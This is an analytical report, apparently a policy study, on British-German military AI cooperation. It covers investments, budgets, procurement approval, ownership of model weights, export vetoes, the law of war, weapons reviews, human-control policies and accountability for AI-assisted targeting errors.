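| Helsing | Underwater glider drones in Plymouth | £350 million | Founders and private investors, including Spotify founder Daniel Ek's investment firm; Saab bought about 5% in 2023 |
| ARX Robotics | Uncrewed vehicles | £45 million, 90 jobs | Founders and venture funds |
| Stark | Drones in Wiltshire | 100 jobs, no sum given | Founders and venture funds, with Peter Thiel among the backers |
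| Rheinmetall | Gun barrels and Boxer vehicles in Telford | "Hundreds" of jobs, no sum given | Shareholders, through the Frankfurt stock exchange |

These promises date from 2025 and don't show how much the companies have spent since. The British government described Helsing's £350 million as investment in AI but announced it together with a drone factory, so it is unclear how much will pay for software. Rheinmetall has the longest record of the four. It already builds the Boxer in a joint company with Britain's BAE Systems. Fiorenza's *Germany and UK expand co-operation from Boxer to gun barrel production* mentions the joint company's production line in Telford.

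Britain and Germany also have small indirect stakes in ARX and Stark through the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture fund that both governments put money into. These stakes give the governments a share of any profit but no right to see the companies' code.

British companies in Germany mostly make engines and missiles. Rolls-Royce builds aircraft engines near Berlin and diesel engines for ships and tanks on Lake Constance, and BAE owns 37.5% of the missile maker MBDA, which has a German subsidiary. No British company has won any of the main Bundeswehr AI contracts made public so far. The two countries' equipment group met in London on 15 October 2026, and a panel with industry followed at the German embassy. The company speakers named in EconoTimes' *UK and Germany Deepen Defense Industry Cooperation in London Talks* (2026) came from Rolls-Royce and the missile start-up Hypersonica, neither of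 which is mainly an AI supplier.

British purchasing policy gives German firms a good reason to open British plants. In *The Defence Investment Plan* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), the government promises to "buy British by default" in priority sectors and to publish a definition of a British company. It wants to favour firms with a "genuine, substantive presence" in the country. Helsing's Plymouth site could help it win British orders if a factory and local staff are enough to meet the definition, but may help much less if the government looks at where a company's owners or headquarters are.

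Germany also buys mostly from its own industry, as the Chatham House paper on its procurement list showed. Helsing is an obvious candidate for a joint contract because it has staff in both countries, so each minister could point to domestic jobs. But choosing Helsing could leave British AI firms as subcontractors at best, and the two governments would have to decide whether to accept that.

### Does the Industrial Tech Corridor cover defence?

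The Industrial Tech Corridor, which Burnham and Merz agreed on in Berlin on 8 October 2026, is meant to connect young AI companies with industrial customers. For instance, a Manchester start-up whose software spots faulty welds could meet a German manufacturer with thousands to check.

Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK and Germany target deeper tech collaboration with expanded deal* that the corridor's German backers include the insurer Allianz, the engineering groups Bosch and Siemens, and the energy company RWE. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the corridor "an important step to strengthening our digital sovereignty", which is a broader aim than selling to armed forces.

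The corridor's description doesn't mention defence. That looks deliberate, because the same statement from the Prime Minister's Office includes "defence interests" in its item on space. An AI company could use a contact it makes there to sell to an army later, but the corridor offers no military contracts.

Its first roundtable, for chief executives and senior officials, was due "later in the autumn". No report of it seems to have appeared by early December, so the governments may have held it without publicity or delayed it. The roundtable is separate from the military AI talks planned for 2027.

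The leaders named no sum for the corridor either. The only technology budget in their statement was €19.5 million for ten quantum research projects, just under €2 million each. A joint AI research scheme could start at a similar size, which would be enough to pay for a few university teams but not to equip a brigade.

### The British money, and why Healey resigned

John Healey, who had signed the Trinity House Agreement for Britain, resigned as defence secretary on 11 June 2026. He accused the government of failing to commit enough money to protect the country and warned that the coming Defence Investment Plan risked making Britain "less safe", according to AFP's *Dan Jarvis named new UK defence minister* (2026).

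The dispute was about the plan meant to fund the promises of the 2025 defence review. In January, British newspapers had put the ministry's shortfall at about £28 billion over four years. Starmer replied that his spending plans would allow the armed forces to modernise, and within hours he gave Healey's job to Dan Jarvis, a former army officer who had been security minister.

Starmer published the plan on 30 June, in one of his last acts as prime minister. By 21 July both the prime minister and the defence secretary had changed again (Thomas, 2026, *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary*). Burnham had replaced Starmer, and Streeting had become the third defence secretary of the year. Pistorius remained German defence minister throughout. When Britain agreed to add AI to the partnership, its defence secretary had therefore neither negotiated the original agreement nor written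 the plan that would have to fund the AI work.

The plan did settle the ministry's budget up to the spring of 2030, adding £15 billion over four years to what the government had agreed in 2025. If the £28 billion gap reported by newspapers was right and the two figures measure the same thing, the extra money covers a little over half of it, and cuts or delays would have to cover the rest.

| Financial year | British defence budget | "AI and autonomy" | Share |
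|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | £68.3 billion | £380 million | 0.6% |
| 2027/28 | £73.8 billion | £700 million | 0.9% |
| 2028/29 | £76.5 billion | £1.2 billion | 1.6% |
| 2029/30 | £79.1 billion | £1.3 billion | 1.6% |

The AI line more than triples, but it also includes autonomy, so it probably pays for some machines as well as software. The sums for named AI projects are much smaller. Taskforce RAID, meant to get AI tools to soldiers in bursts of six to nine months, receives £100 million over four years. Another £100 million goes to decision-support software under Project FRONTIER and to related work. The army gets £80 million for AI that helps commanders, and £20 million goes to AI for underwater surveillance. These sums total £300 million, about 0.1% of the four-year budget.

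The Digital Targeting Web, Britain's network for passing on targets, gets £1.8 billion. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, calls this money additional, but the ministry's table lists it as spending on the web over the four years, so it may include some of the £1 billion or more that the government had already promised in 2025.

None of this money is reserved for work with Germany. The chapter on AI lists AUKUS and the GCAP fighter as places for international AI projects. The plan mentions Germany elsewhere, as a partner for long-range missiles and artillery. The plan is four months older than the Berlin agreement, so the omission is weak evidence of what Streeting wants, but it means he has to find the money in a budget his predecessors divided up.

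A new financial rule could make that harder. The ministry will start work on a new capability only when its top civil servant judges it affordable within the whole budget. This is a sensible response to years in which the ministry bought more than it could pay for. Small joint trials could probably go ahead under Taskforce RAID or another existing programme, but a new British-German system would have to pass the test and compete with everything else on the ministry's list.

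Critics doubt that the plan has solved the underlying problem. The Aviationist's *The UK’s £298B Defence Investment Plan At A Glance* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the plan is "Creative Accounting" and argues that it raises more questions than it answers. Defence spending reaches 2.7% of GDP in 2027/28 and is still 2.7% at the end of the decade. The government promises 3% in the next parliament but leaves the funding to a later spending review. The ministry must report to Parliament on the plan every year, starting by July 2027. If Britain has found money for joint AI by then, the first report could show it.

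### The German money, and how parliament approves contracts

Germany's regular defence budget for 2026 was about €82.7 billion. Another €25.5 billion came from the special fund that parliament created after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, for a total of roughly €108 billion. Britain's £68.3 billion is about €80 billion. The gap should widen, because the German government's 2025 financial plan projected that the regular budget would rise to about €153 billion in 2029.

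Germany can afford this by borrowing. In March 2025 parliament changed the constitution so that defence spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the national debt limit. A German defence minister can therefore persuade the finance ministry much more easily than a British defence secretary, who has to take money from another ministry or persuade the Treasury to raise taxes or borrow within its own rules.

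Germany doesn't seem to publish a single figure for military AI comparable to the British one. Its spending is spread across drones, surveillance, aircraft, computer networks and research. The first orders for the three loitering munitions total over €800 million, but most of that pays for airframes, warheads and support, so counting it all as AI spending would greatly overstate the German total.

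Even when the budget includes the money, the Bundestag's budget committee has to approve any defence purchase worth more than €25 million. The procurement office first negotiates a contract that is ready to sign. The defence ministry then sends a proposal to the finance ministry, which checks it and passes it to the committee. Members can approve the purchase, postpone it or attach conditions, as they did when they capped the drone contracts. The procurement office signs only after they approve.

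The committee meets only in weeks when the German parliament is sitting, and proposals pile up before the summer and Christmas breaks. A contract that misses the December meetings may have to wait until late January. Britain's Parliament does not vote on individual contracts. It approves the ministry's yearly spending as a whole, and the ministry and the Treasury decide on large projects together.

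The German threshold could influence how the two countries begin. Germany could spend €10 million on a trial without a committee vote, but would need one to spend €40 million on a joint system. Officials in a hurry might therefore prefer several small experiments. That would be reasonable if each tested something different, but splitting a single purchase to avoid the committee would annoy the members whose approval the project would need later.

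### Who would own the code, the data and the weights?

An AI system has at least three parts that somebody can own or control. The code is the program that people write. The data are the pictures or signals used for training. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that the model learns from the data, and without them the code can't recognise anything.

Copyright protects work by human authors, and it is unsettled whether that covers a model's weights, which are numbers calculated by a computer. Companies therefore protect weights mainly through secrecy and contracts. A ministry that pays for training may have bought only the right to use the weights if the contract doesn't mention them.

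The British and German ministries haven't said how they would divide any of this. They could choose among three arrangements, with roughly these results.

| | Joint contract | One country buys the other's product | Shared standards, separate purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Usually the company, with rights of use for both ministries | The company | Each country's own supplier |
| Data | Both ministries, under an agreement on sharing | Each ministry keeps its own | Each ministry keeps its own, apart from any shared test set |
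| Weights | Open until the contract settles it | The company, with a copy for the buyer | Each country's supplier or ministry |
| Exports | Both governments may have a say | The seller's government has most control | Each government decides for its own product |

A joint contract would let Britain and Germany share the development cost and demand the same rights. The two countries recently bought RCH 155 test vehicles together, though AI, unlike a gun, needs retraining. OCCAR, a European organisation that manages joint arms programmes, including the Boxer, could sign and run an AI contract for both.

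The hardest question in such a contract is what rights the ministries get to technology the company already had. Suppose Helsing takes a detector it developed at its own expense and trains it further on 50,000 British and 50,000 German pictures. The ministries might own the improvement, but they couldn't run it without Helsing's original model. They would need a permanent right to use and change the original, or a sealed copy held by a third party in case the company fails or refuses to continue. Companies charge more for such rights, because a customer with the full model can take its next order elsewhere.

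Buying the partner's finished product is quicker. Britain would do this if it ordered Helsing's HX-2, which its army has already tried. The buyer gets a working product but relies on the seller for updates. If the model performs badly on the buyer's cameras, the buyer may also have to give the seller its own pictures. Unless the contract limits how the seller uses them, the buyer could help improve a product that the seller then sells to others at full price.

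If Britain and Germany share standards but buy separately, each keeps control of its own software. This option costs the most, since both pay for development, but it lets them start without agreeing on an owner. It seems the best choice for the first year or two, because the governments don't yet know what they want to build. A joint contract for an undefined product would mostly protect the company that wrote the first version.

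Germany's decision to own the basic design for its uncrewed combat aircraft suggests that it would ask for strong rights in a joint contract. British practice is more mixed. In one version of its standard contract terms the ministry owns the results, and in others the company owns them and the ministry may use them. The two sides could write a common clause on weights before they choose a project, which would take little more than lawyers' time.

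### How a German licence can stop a British sale

The Eurofighter shows how one country can block another's exports of a jointly built weapon. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain share its production. Airbus makes the centre fuselage in Germany, and BAE assembles British-led export orders at Warton in Lancashire. Each centre fuselage for those orders needs a German export licence, and the German government considers the final customer as well as Britain. If it refuses, BAE cannot complete the aircraft.

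Britain and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum in March 2018 about the sale of 48 Eurofighter aircraft. That autumn, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, Germany stopped arms exports to the kingdom. It did not drop its objection to the sale until January 2024, and by then Saudi Arabia had also been talking to France about its Rafale fighter.

Germany also long withheld its consent to the sale to Türkiye, partly because of Türkiye's conduct towards its neighbours and its domestic opposition. It agreed in July 2025, the month Starmer and Merz signed the Kensington Treaty. Britain and Türkiye completed the deal that October, and the British ministry values it at £8 billion. Germany's approval made the sale possible, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the treaty led Germany to agree.

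The treaty's list of projects, published by the German Federal Government, includes "joint export campaigns for jointly produced equipment". In July 2025, the list also described Britain's accession to an arms export agreement among Germany, France and Spain as "imminent", without giving a date.

France and Germany concluded that agreement in 2019, and Spain joined later. For weapons that governments develop together, a partner should object to an export only if the export directly harms its own interests or national security. It must object promptly, and the partners then look for another solution. If one country's parts make up less than 20% of a product's value, that country should normally grant its licence without delay, although some types of equipment are exempt from this rule.

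These rules would make a British sale easier to plan, but Germany could still veto it. A government can define its national security broadly, and a case like Khashoggi's murder could lead a future chancellor to refuse. The agreement mainly makes refusals exceptional and requires the refusing country to explain its decision to its partners.

### Do export rules cover software and trained models?

British and German export controls cover military AI in many cases. Both countries base their military export lists on one agreed by dozens of countries under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international system for controlling arms and sensitive technology. The lists include software specially designed for military equipment and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. Sending a file abroad counts as an export, and giving someone in another country access to it on a server can count too.

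The lists don't have a separate entry for model weights. The weights of a detector trained to guide a loitering munition would very probably count as military software or technology. Those of a general language model that an officer uses to summarise emails probably would not. A general image model that an army has retrained on pictures of tanks is harder to classify, because the original may be free to download while the retrained version is not. The two governments would benefit from agreeing early on how to classify such cases, since a company could otherwise get a different answer in each country.

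The 20% rule also works poorly for software. Officials can compare the price of a gearbox with the price of the vehicle it goes into. But suppose a British drone costs £100,000 and runs a German model whose licence costs £5,000. The German share by price is 5%, yet the model may have cost £30 million to develop, and the drone can't find its target without it. The German company could also lower the licence fee and charge more for support, which would lower the German share without changing the drone.

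Joint training creates another problem, because nobody can reliably remove the German contribution from a model trained on both countries' pictures. If Berlin objects to the export of a German gearbox, a British manufacturer can try to replace it with one from elsewhere, even if that takes years. If Berlin objects to the export of a jointly trained model, Britain would have to train a new one without German data and test it again. It could prepare by keeping a purely British version from the start, though that would give up part of the saving from working together.

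Export rules also apply between the two partners. Since Brexit, Britain has been outside the EU's simplified system for moving military goods between member states. Both countries have general licences that make many transfers to close allies easier, but engineers still have to check whether each model or update qualifies. If a model changes every week, a licence that covers only one version would be out of date within a week.

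### How likely is a deadlock?

Critics of the partnership have reasons to expect delay. The Council on Geostrategy's *Next generation UK-German defence capability collaboration* describes progress under Trinity House as slow and says "exclusionary" EU schemes have complicated it. The Eurofighter also gives British companies reason to worry that they could spend years building a product with Germany, then lose their best foreign customer if Berlin blocks the export. Some manufacturers have advertised equipment as "German-free" for this reason.

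The two governments say they now want to sell together, and they have put joint export campaigns on the leaders' project list. The Türkiye deal shows that Germany can approve a controversial sale. Germany also has a stronger commercial interest in exports than it used to, because companies such as Helsing and Stark need foreign orders too. Britain could also veto a German sale by refusing a licence for a system that uses British software.

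The governments' answer is fairly convincing for sales to NATO members and other close partners. It is weaker for the Gulf states, where the old disagreement over exports could return after another war or murder. AI may worsen it, since a buyer could use a surveillance model against its own citizens. German politicians who defend strict export controls would see a veto on Gulf sales as the controls working properly.

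Britain and Germany could reduce the risk by agreeing on a list of acceptable customers before anyone trains a joint model. For countries that aren't on the list, they could set a deadline for objections and decide who pays if one side withdraws consent. The list would be uncomfortable to negotiate, especially with Saudi Arabia as a possible customer, but compromise would be easier before they had spent the money.

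## What rules on human control and the law of war would a joint system have to meet?

A joint British-German system would have to comply with the law of war, which binds both countries through the same treaty, and with each country's own policy on military AI. The EU's AI law exempts military systems, and a UN conference in November 2026 failed to start negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons. Both governments promise human control over weapons. Germany also wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, whereas Britain has no list of forbidden systems and judges each by how it works.

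### The law that already binds both countries

Britain and Germany are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in wars between states. It doesn't mention AI, but its rules apply to an attack whatever software the attacker uses.

Under the rule of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A lorry parked behind a farm is a lawful target if it is carrying shells to the front, but not if it is carrying flour to a village. It can look the same from the air in either case. Even if a detector never mistakes a lorry for anything else, someone still has to find out where the lorry came from to judge whether it is a lawful target.

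The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software might estimate how many people are in a farmhouse, but there is no agreed formula for weighing their lives against the advantage of destroying a load of shells, so a commander has to make that judgement.

The rule of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, and to call off the attack if they turn out to be wrong about it. What is feasible depends on the time available. But an army that buys AI to cut checking from ten minutes to one has chosen to give its officers less time, and it would be odd if that choice also reduced their legal duty to check.

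The two countries read the protocol slightly differently. It requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that this rule applies only if substantial doubt remains and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. Germany did not add that qualification. The two armies might therefore want a shared detector to reach different confidence scores before it proposes a target.

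### Weapons reviews, and software that keeps changing

Article 36 of the protocol requires a country to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a country studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so both the developer and the buyer must review it. The treaty doesn't specify who should do the review, and governments don't have to publish the results.

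The article covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as new weapons. It is debatable whether a decision-support system counts as a weapon, but a program that proposes targets affects attacks so directly that it would be prudent to review it. A program that predicts gearbox failures would be very unlikely to need a review.

Software that keeps learning after its review poses a harder problem. Suppose reviewers approve a detector that wrongly marks two tractors in every hundred as missile launchers, and it then learns in the field from the targets that operators confirm. If tired operators confirm a few tractors by mistake, the software may treat them as examples of launchers, and a month later it might wrongly mark ten in every hundred. The software in use would then differ from the version the reviewers approved.

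The simplest remedy is to switch off learning in the field and let developers retrain the model at home, so they can test each version before soldiers receive it. This makes the changes visible but doesn't settle when a new legal review is due, because Article 36 sets no threshold.

British policy deals with part of this, mainly in JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). After an update, staff must test both the old and the new behaviour, since retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well. If a system is meant to change in use, they must also have procedures to keep its behaviour acceptable. The directive requires legal advice at the start of a project and at later relevant stages, but it doesn't set out how an Article 36 review works.

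The lawyers could approve limits instead of a single version. They could set a list of object types, an area of use and a maximum false-alarm rate on a fixed set of pictures. An update within those limits would need only a short check. If developers extended a vehicle detector to cover people, they would need a full review.

A weapon that could learn to attack new kinds of object without anyone's approval may already be illegal. In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) commented on a UN draft that would prohibit autonomous weapons if users can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC argued that this provision, together with the draft's requirements for predictability and traceability, reflects the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. On that view, such a weapon would be unlawful even if states never agree on a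 new treaty.

### Why the EU AI Act doesn't apply

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems sold or used in the EU. Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU exempted them because its members remain responsible for their own national security and because it considers the law of war better suited to military operations.

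The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A German company that sells a vehicle detector only to the Bundeswehr is exempt, but if it also sells the detector to the border police, it has to comply with the act for that use. A joint British-German product could therefore come under the act later through a civilian customer, even though the act never applied to either army's use of it.

Britain is outside the EU, so the act wouldn't bind its defence ministry in any case. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain and the EU both signed in September 2024, also excludes national defence.

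### What each country says about human control

The British Ministry of Defence published five principles for defence AI in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022): human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. JSP 936 turns these into instructions, which are compulsory where it uses "must" and recommended where it uses "should".

Germany (2024) wrote in a two-page paper to a UN meeting that weapons should only be "developed, deployed, or used within a framework of human control". The table compares this with the British wording.

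| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Main wording | "meaningful human control exercised through context-appropriate human involvement" | "within a framework of human control" |
| Fully autonomous weapons | No list of forbidden systems | Seeks an "effective prohibition" |
| Other AI in weapons | Approval according to ethical risk | Seeks international regulation of autonomous functions |
| Detailed public instructions | JSP 936, Part 1 | None of comparable detail appears to be public |

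The main difference is in the second row. Under JSP 936, whether a system complies depends on how it does something rather than what it does. The ministry accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a careful team could make an idea acceptable. Germany starts instead from a category of weapon that it thinks nobody should have.

In practice the gap may be small. Suppose an army releases a loitering munition that may attack only armoured vehicles, within a two-kilometre square, for 20 minutes. People have chosen the target type, the place and the time, but nobody confirms the strike. British policy could allow this if those limits give people enough control. Germany's paper doesn't define "fully autonomous", so it is unclear whether its ban would cover such a weapon. Germany saw broad agreement among states on the substance, whatever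 words they use.

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish treat human involvement as running through a system's whole life, including the choice of training data long before an officer sees a target. This is a sensible way to look at software, but a government could use it as an excuse to remove the officer, since it could always point to earlier human decisions.

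JSP 936 has its own weakness in how it rates risk. Staff rate the ethical risk of each use of AI, and the rating determines who has to approve it. Projects with either of the two highest ratings go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. But staff rate the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so a targeting tool could get a modest rating because its designers expect an officer to catch its mistakes. The ministry gives special attention to AI that applies force, which should make this less likely.

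The Bundeswehr's guidance is harder to assess because its revised AI concept doesn't seem to have led to public approval steps like the British ones. The Bundeswehr describes a decision by the operator for its loitering munitions. This is stricter than the wording Germany uses at the UN, but it applies to two weapons and isn't a general rule.

### Britain and Germany at the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

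Britain and Germany have mostly worked in different groups there. A list kept by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, shows that Germany submitted a 2025 working paper with France and nine other European countries, while Britain submitted one with the United States and nine others. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the British paper as draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures" based on the law of war. Britain was evidently willing to discuss prohibitions, at least ones that follow from existing law.

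Britain and Germany split most clearly in September 2025, when 42 states, including Germany, declared that the draft text was ready for negotiations. Their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Britain didn't sign, although part of that phrase could have come from a British policy paper. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) listed 44 states in a UN paper they submitted for the group that autumn, again with Germany and without Britain.

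Article 36, a campaign group named after the weapons review clause, criticised the British decision in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. It complained that Britain kept calling the CCW the best forum but wouldn't support the next step there. The British government said it preferred to finish the discussions already under way. The United Kingdom (2025) called the draft "the best opportunity for this group to fulfill its mandate". In *Autonomous Weapons*, Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty (2025) told Parliament that conclusions reached by consensus would have the most impact. That is true if states reach consensus, but waiting for it gives a veto to governments that want no rules.

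The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a later United Nations meeting. The treaty's review conference followed in Geneva in mid-November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the proposal shrank during the week:

- A clear majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" stood in the text as an alternative to "negotiate".
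- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument", with no promise that it would be binding.
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, but a law professor's site describes the result similarly. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 member states couldn't agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Three days later, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put warfare "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

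The outcome means Britain and Germany can hardly expect the CCW to settle their differences before they start joint work. Even a strong treaty might not have helped much, because the talks concern autonomous weapons, and a joint tool may well leave the decision to a person. UN members have discussed targeting software outside those talks. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* describes a meeting in Geneva where participants considered proposals ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but didn't agree on any of them.

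### Two broader promises made in 2026

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in Spain in February 2026. Britain and Germany were among the 35 of the 85 countries attending that signed its declaration, Reuters reported. China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not sign, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The declaration isn't binding, but Britain and Germany could use it as a common starting text. REAIM concentrates on common definitions and risk assessment, and participants have also suggested a database of military AI incidents, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. The two governments could start one between themselves.

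On 30 November, four weeks after the Berlin meeting, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

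None of these subjects is specific to armed forces. Taken literally, "always" would include weapons, but the appeal creates no duty for the defence ministry and doesn't change JSP 936. Still, Britain could find it politically awkward to campaign for human control at the G20 while resisting firm wording on weapons in Geneva.

### Does the officer really decide?

Critics of targeting AI argue that a person who has to approve each proposal may simply approve whatever the machine proposes. Their best-known example is Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. Lagona's *A Race Without Rules* summarises interviews that Israeli intelligence officers gave to the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. They said that Lavender listed about 37,000 people as suspected militants and that officers often spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male. The Israeli military disputes this account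 and says that its analysts verify targets independently.

Laboratory studies show that the problem isn't limited to one army. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without one. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when they could see instruments with the correct readings.

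However, people differ in how much they trust machines. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in 2024 in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system. The people who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the study can't show how a trained targeting officer would behave. But it suggests that a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse.

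The same failure can kill allied troops. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators had very little time to decide whether to fire.

Supporters reply that armies can design the officer's job better. JSP 936 says staff should identify other sources of information when AI gives an operator advice, and an expert should check AI output that supports risky decisions. An army could also mix known false targets into training sessions and measure how many each officer rejects. An officer who rejects eight out of ten provides a useful check, but one who rejects only one is mostly there to take the blame.

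### Would AI make fewer mistakes than people?

The strongest case for using AI in targeting is that people already make terrible mistakes. In August 2021 American forces in Kabul followed a white car for hours, decided it belonged to a bomber and killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, including seven children. Investigators found that the team had interpreted what it saw as confirming what it already believed. Software that flagged a child in the footage might have prevented the strike.

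Medicine provides good evidence that AI can help people examine images. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found at least as many cancers as pairs of radiologists working without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. But a hospital can use a biopsy to check whether a patient has cancer, while an army may never learn who was in a car it struck. The army therefore can't measure or correct its error rate in the same way.

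A person and a machine working together may also do worse than one of them alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required decisions. When the AI was the better of the two, people often overruled it at the wrong moments.

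Better accuracy could still lead to more civilian deaths if AI also increases the number of attacks. Suppose a headquarters attacks 100 targets a week and 10% of them are mistakes. If AI cuts that share to 4% but lets the headquarters find and attack 500 targets a week, the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 20 a week.

### Does responsibility disappear?

Many people contribute to one AI-supported attack, including the labeller who marked a tractor as a launcher, the engineer who set the threshold, the official who approved the update and the officer who fired. Each can reasonably say that someone else made the decisive mistake. In March 2026 the UN draft stated that responsibility can't be transferred to machines, a line that Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed. The principle is sound, but it doesn't help an investigator decide which of these people is responsible.

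At a discussion reported in Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Benjamin Tallis of Helsing argued that commanders have always delegated limited tasks and that autonomous weapons continue this practice. Helsing sells such weapons, but the comparison is useful. A commander who sends a platoon to take a bridge remains responsible for the order, and the same should hold for a commander who releases an autonomous munition over a field.

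A sergeant can refuse an illegal order, explain afterwards what he saw and go to prison if he committed a crime. A detector can do none of this, so more of the responsibility has to fall on the people who built, approved and used it. JSP 936 requires the ministry to name those people in advance and leave no "accountability gap", but whether this works will only become clear after a serious error.

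### A German detector in British hands

To see how the rules fit together, suppose a German team trains a detector for missile launchers, and a British unit in Estonia uses it in a war. The detector marks a civilian fuel lorry as a launcher, a British officer approves the strike, and four people die.

Germany would have had to review the detector when it developed it. Britain would have needed its own review before adopting it, because a German approval can't fulfil Britain's duty under Article 36. British lawyers could have used German test results, but they would also have had to consider how British troops would use the detector and on which drones. JSP 936 also requires a senior British official to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, and it requires a written ethics statement.

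If Britain had trained the detector and lent it to Germany, the directive would set a weaker requirement, that the official "should" be satisfied, "as far as possible", that the partner's use would fit British policy. This is understandable, since one government can't supervise another's army, but it means British staff have to check more carefully when they borrow a model than when they lend one.

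If the strike broke the law of war, Britain would be primarily responsible under international law, because its officer ordered it. Germany could share responsibility if it had knowingly helped Britain to break the law, for example by hiding a fault that it knew would lead to illegal strikes. An honest mistake in the training data would probably not be enough.

The officer would commit a war crime only if he acted with the intent or knowledge that the law requires. If he had checked the video and reasonably believed that he saw a launcher, a prosecutor would have no case. The same would probably apply to the German engineer. Quite possibly, nobody would be criminally liable for the deaths of the four civilians.

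Even without AI, a strike can kill civilians and no one be held legally liable. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in American aircraft against two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, and the bombs killed many civilians. Prosecutors closed the criminal case because he had believed only insurgents were there. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected the families' claim for damages, ruling that the usual law on official liability doesn't cover Bundeswehr operations abroad. If AI were involved, investigators would also have to ask why the machine was wrong, and in a joint project some of the evidence would be in the other country.

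Britain and Germany should therefore agree before any deployment to give each other's investigators the software version, training records and recorded confidence scores. They could also promise compensation without waiting for a court to find fault, and divide the cost by a fixed formula. Neither government has announced anything of this sort.

### What the two parliaments could see

| | British Parliament | Bundestag |
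|---|---|---|
| Sending armed forces into action | No legal right to a vote, though governments have sometimes held one | Must approve armed operations abroad |
| Legal review of the detector | Not published | Not published |
| Regular information on AI | A public ministry report | No comparable report known |
| After a fatal error | Defence Committee inquiry, questions to ministers | Defence committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry |

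The Bundestag has more formal power. Its defence committee investigated the Kunduz strike as a committee of inquiry, which can compel witnesses to testify. But members vote on where German troops go, how many go and for how long, not on the software they use. The German brigade in Lithuania has no Bundestag mandate, because it is there to deter an attack rather than on a combat operation. If only British troops used the German-trained detector, the Bundestag would have no deployment to vote on.

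The British Parliament has less say over military action but can see more of the policy. Part 1 of JSP 936 is public, though the risk assessment toolkit in Part 2 isn't. The UK Ministry of Defence also publishes a report on the work of its responsible AI officers. JSP 936 requires each major part of the ministry to certify once a year that its AI is ethically sound, but the certificate goes to a senior civil servant. Ministers then assure Parliament that defence AI is safe, and members have few ways to check.

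Both parliaments could ask for a short joint report each year, with a secret annex for their defence committees. It would list the versions in use, the date of each legal review, the error rates in tests and any version that either army had withdrawn. The British directive already requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves unacceptably, so the ministry should have a record of any withdrawals.
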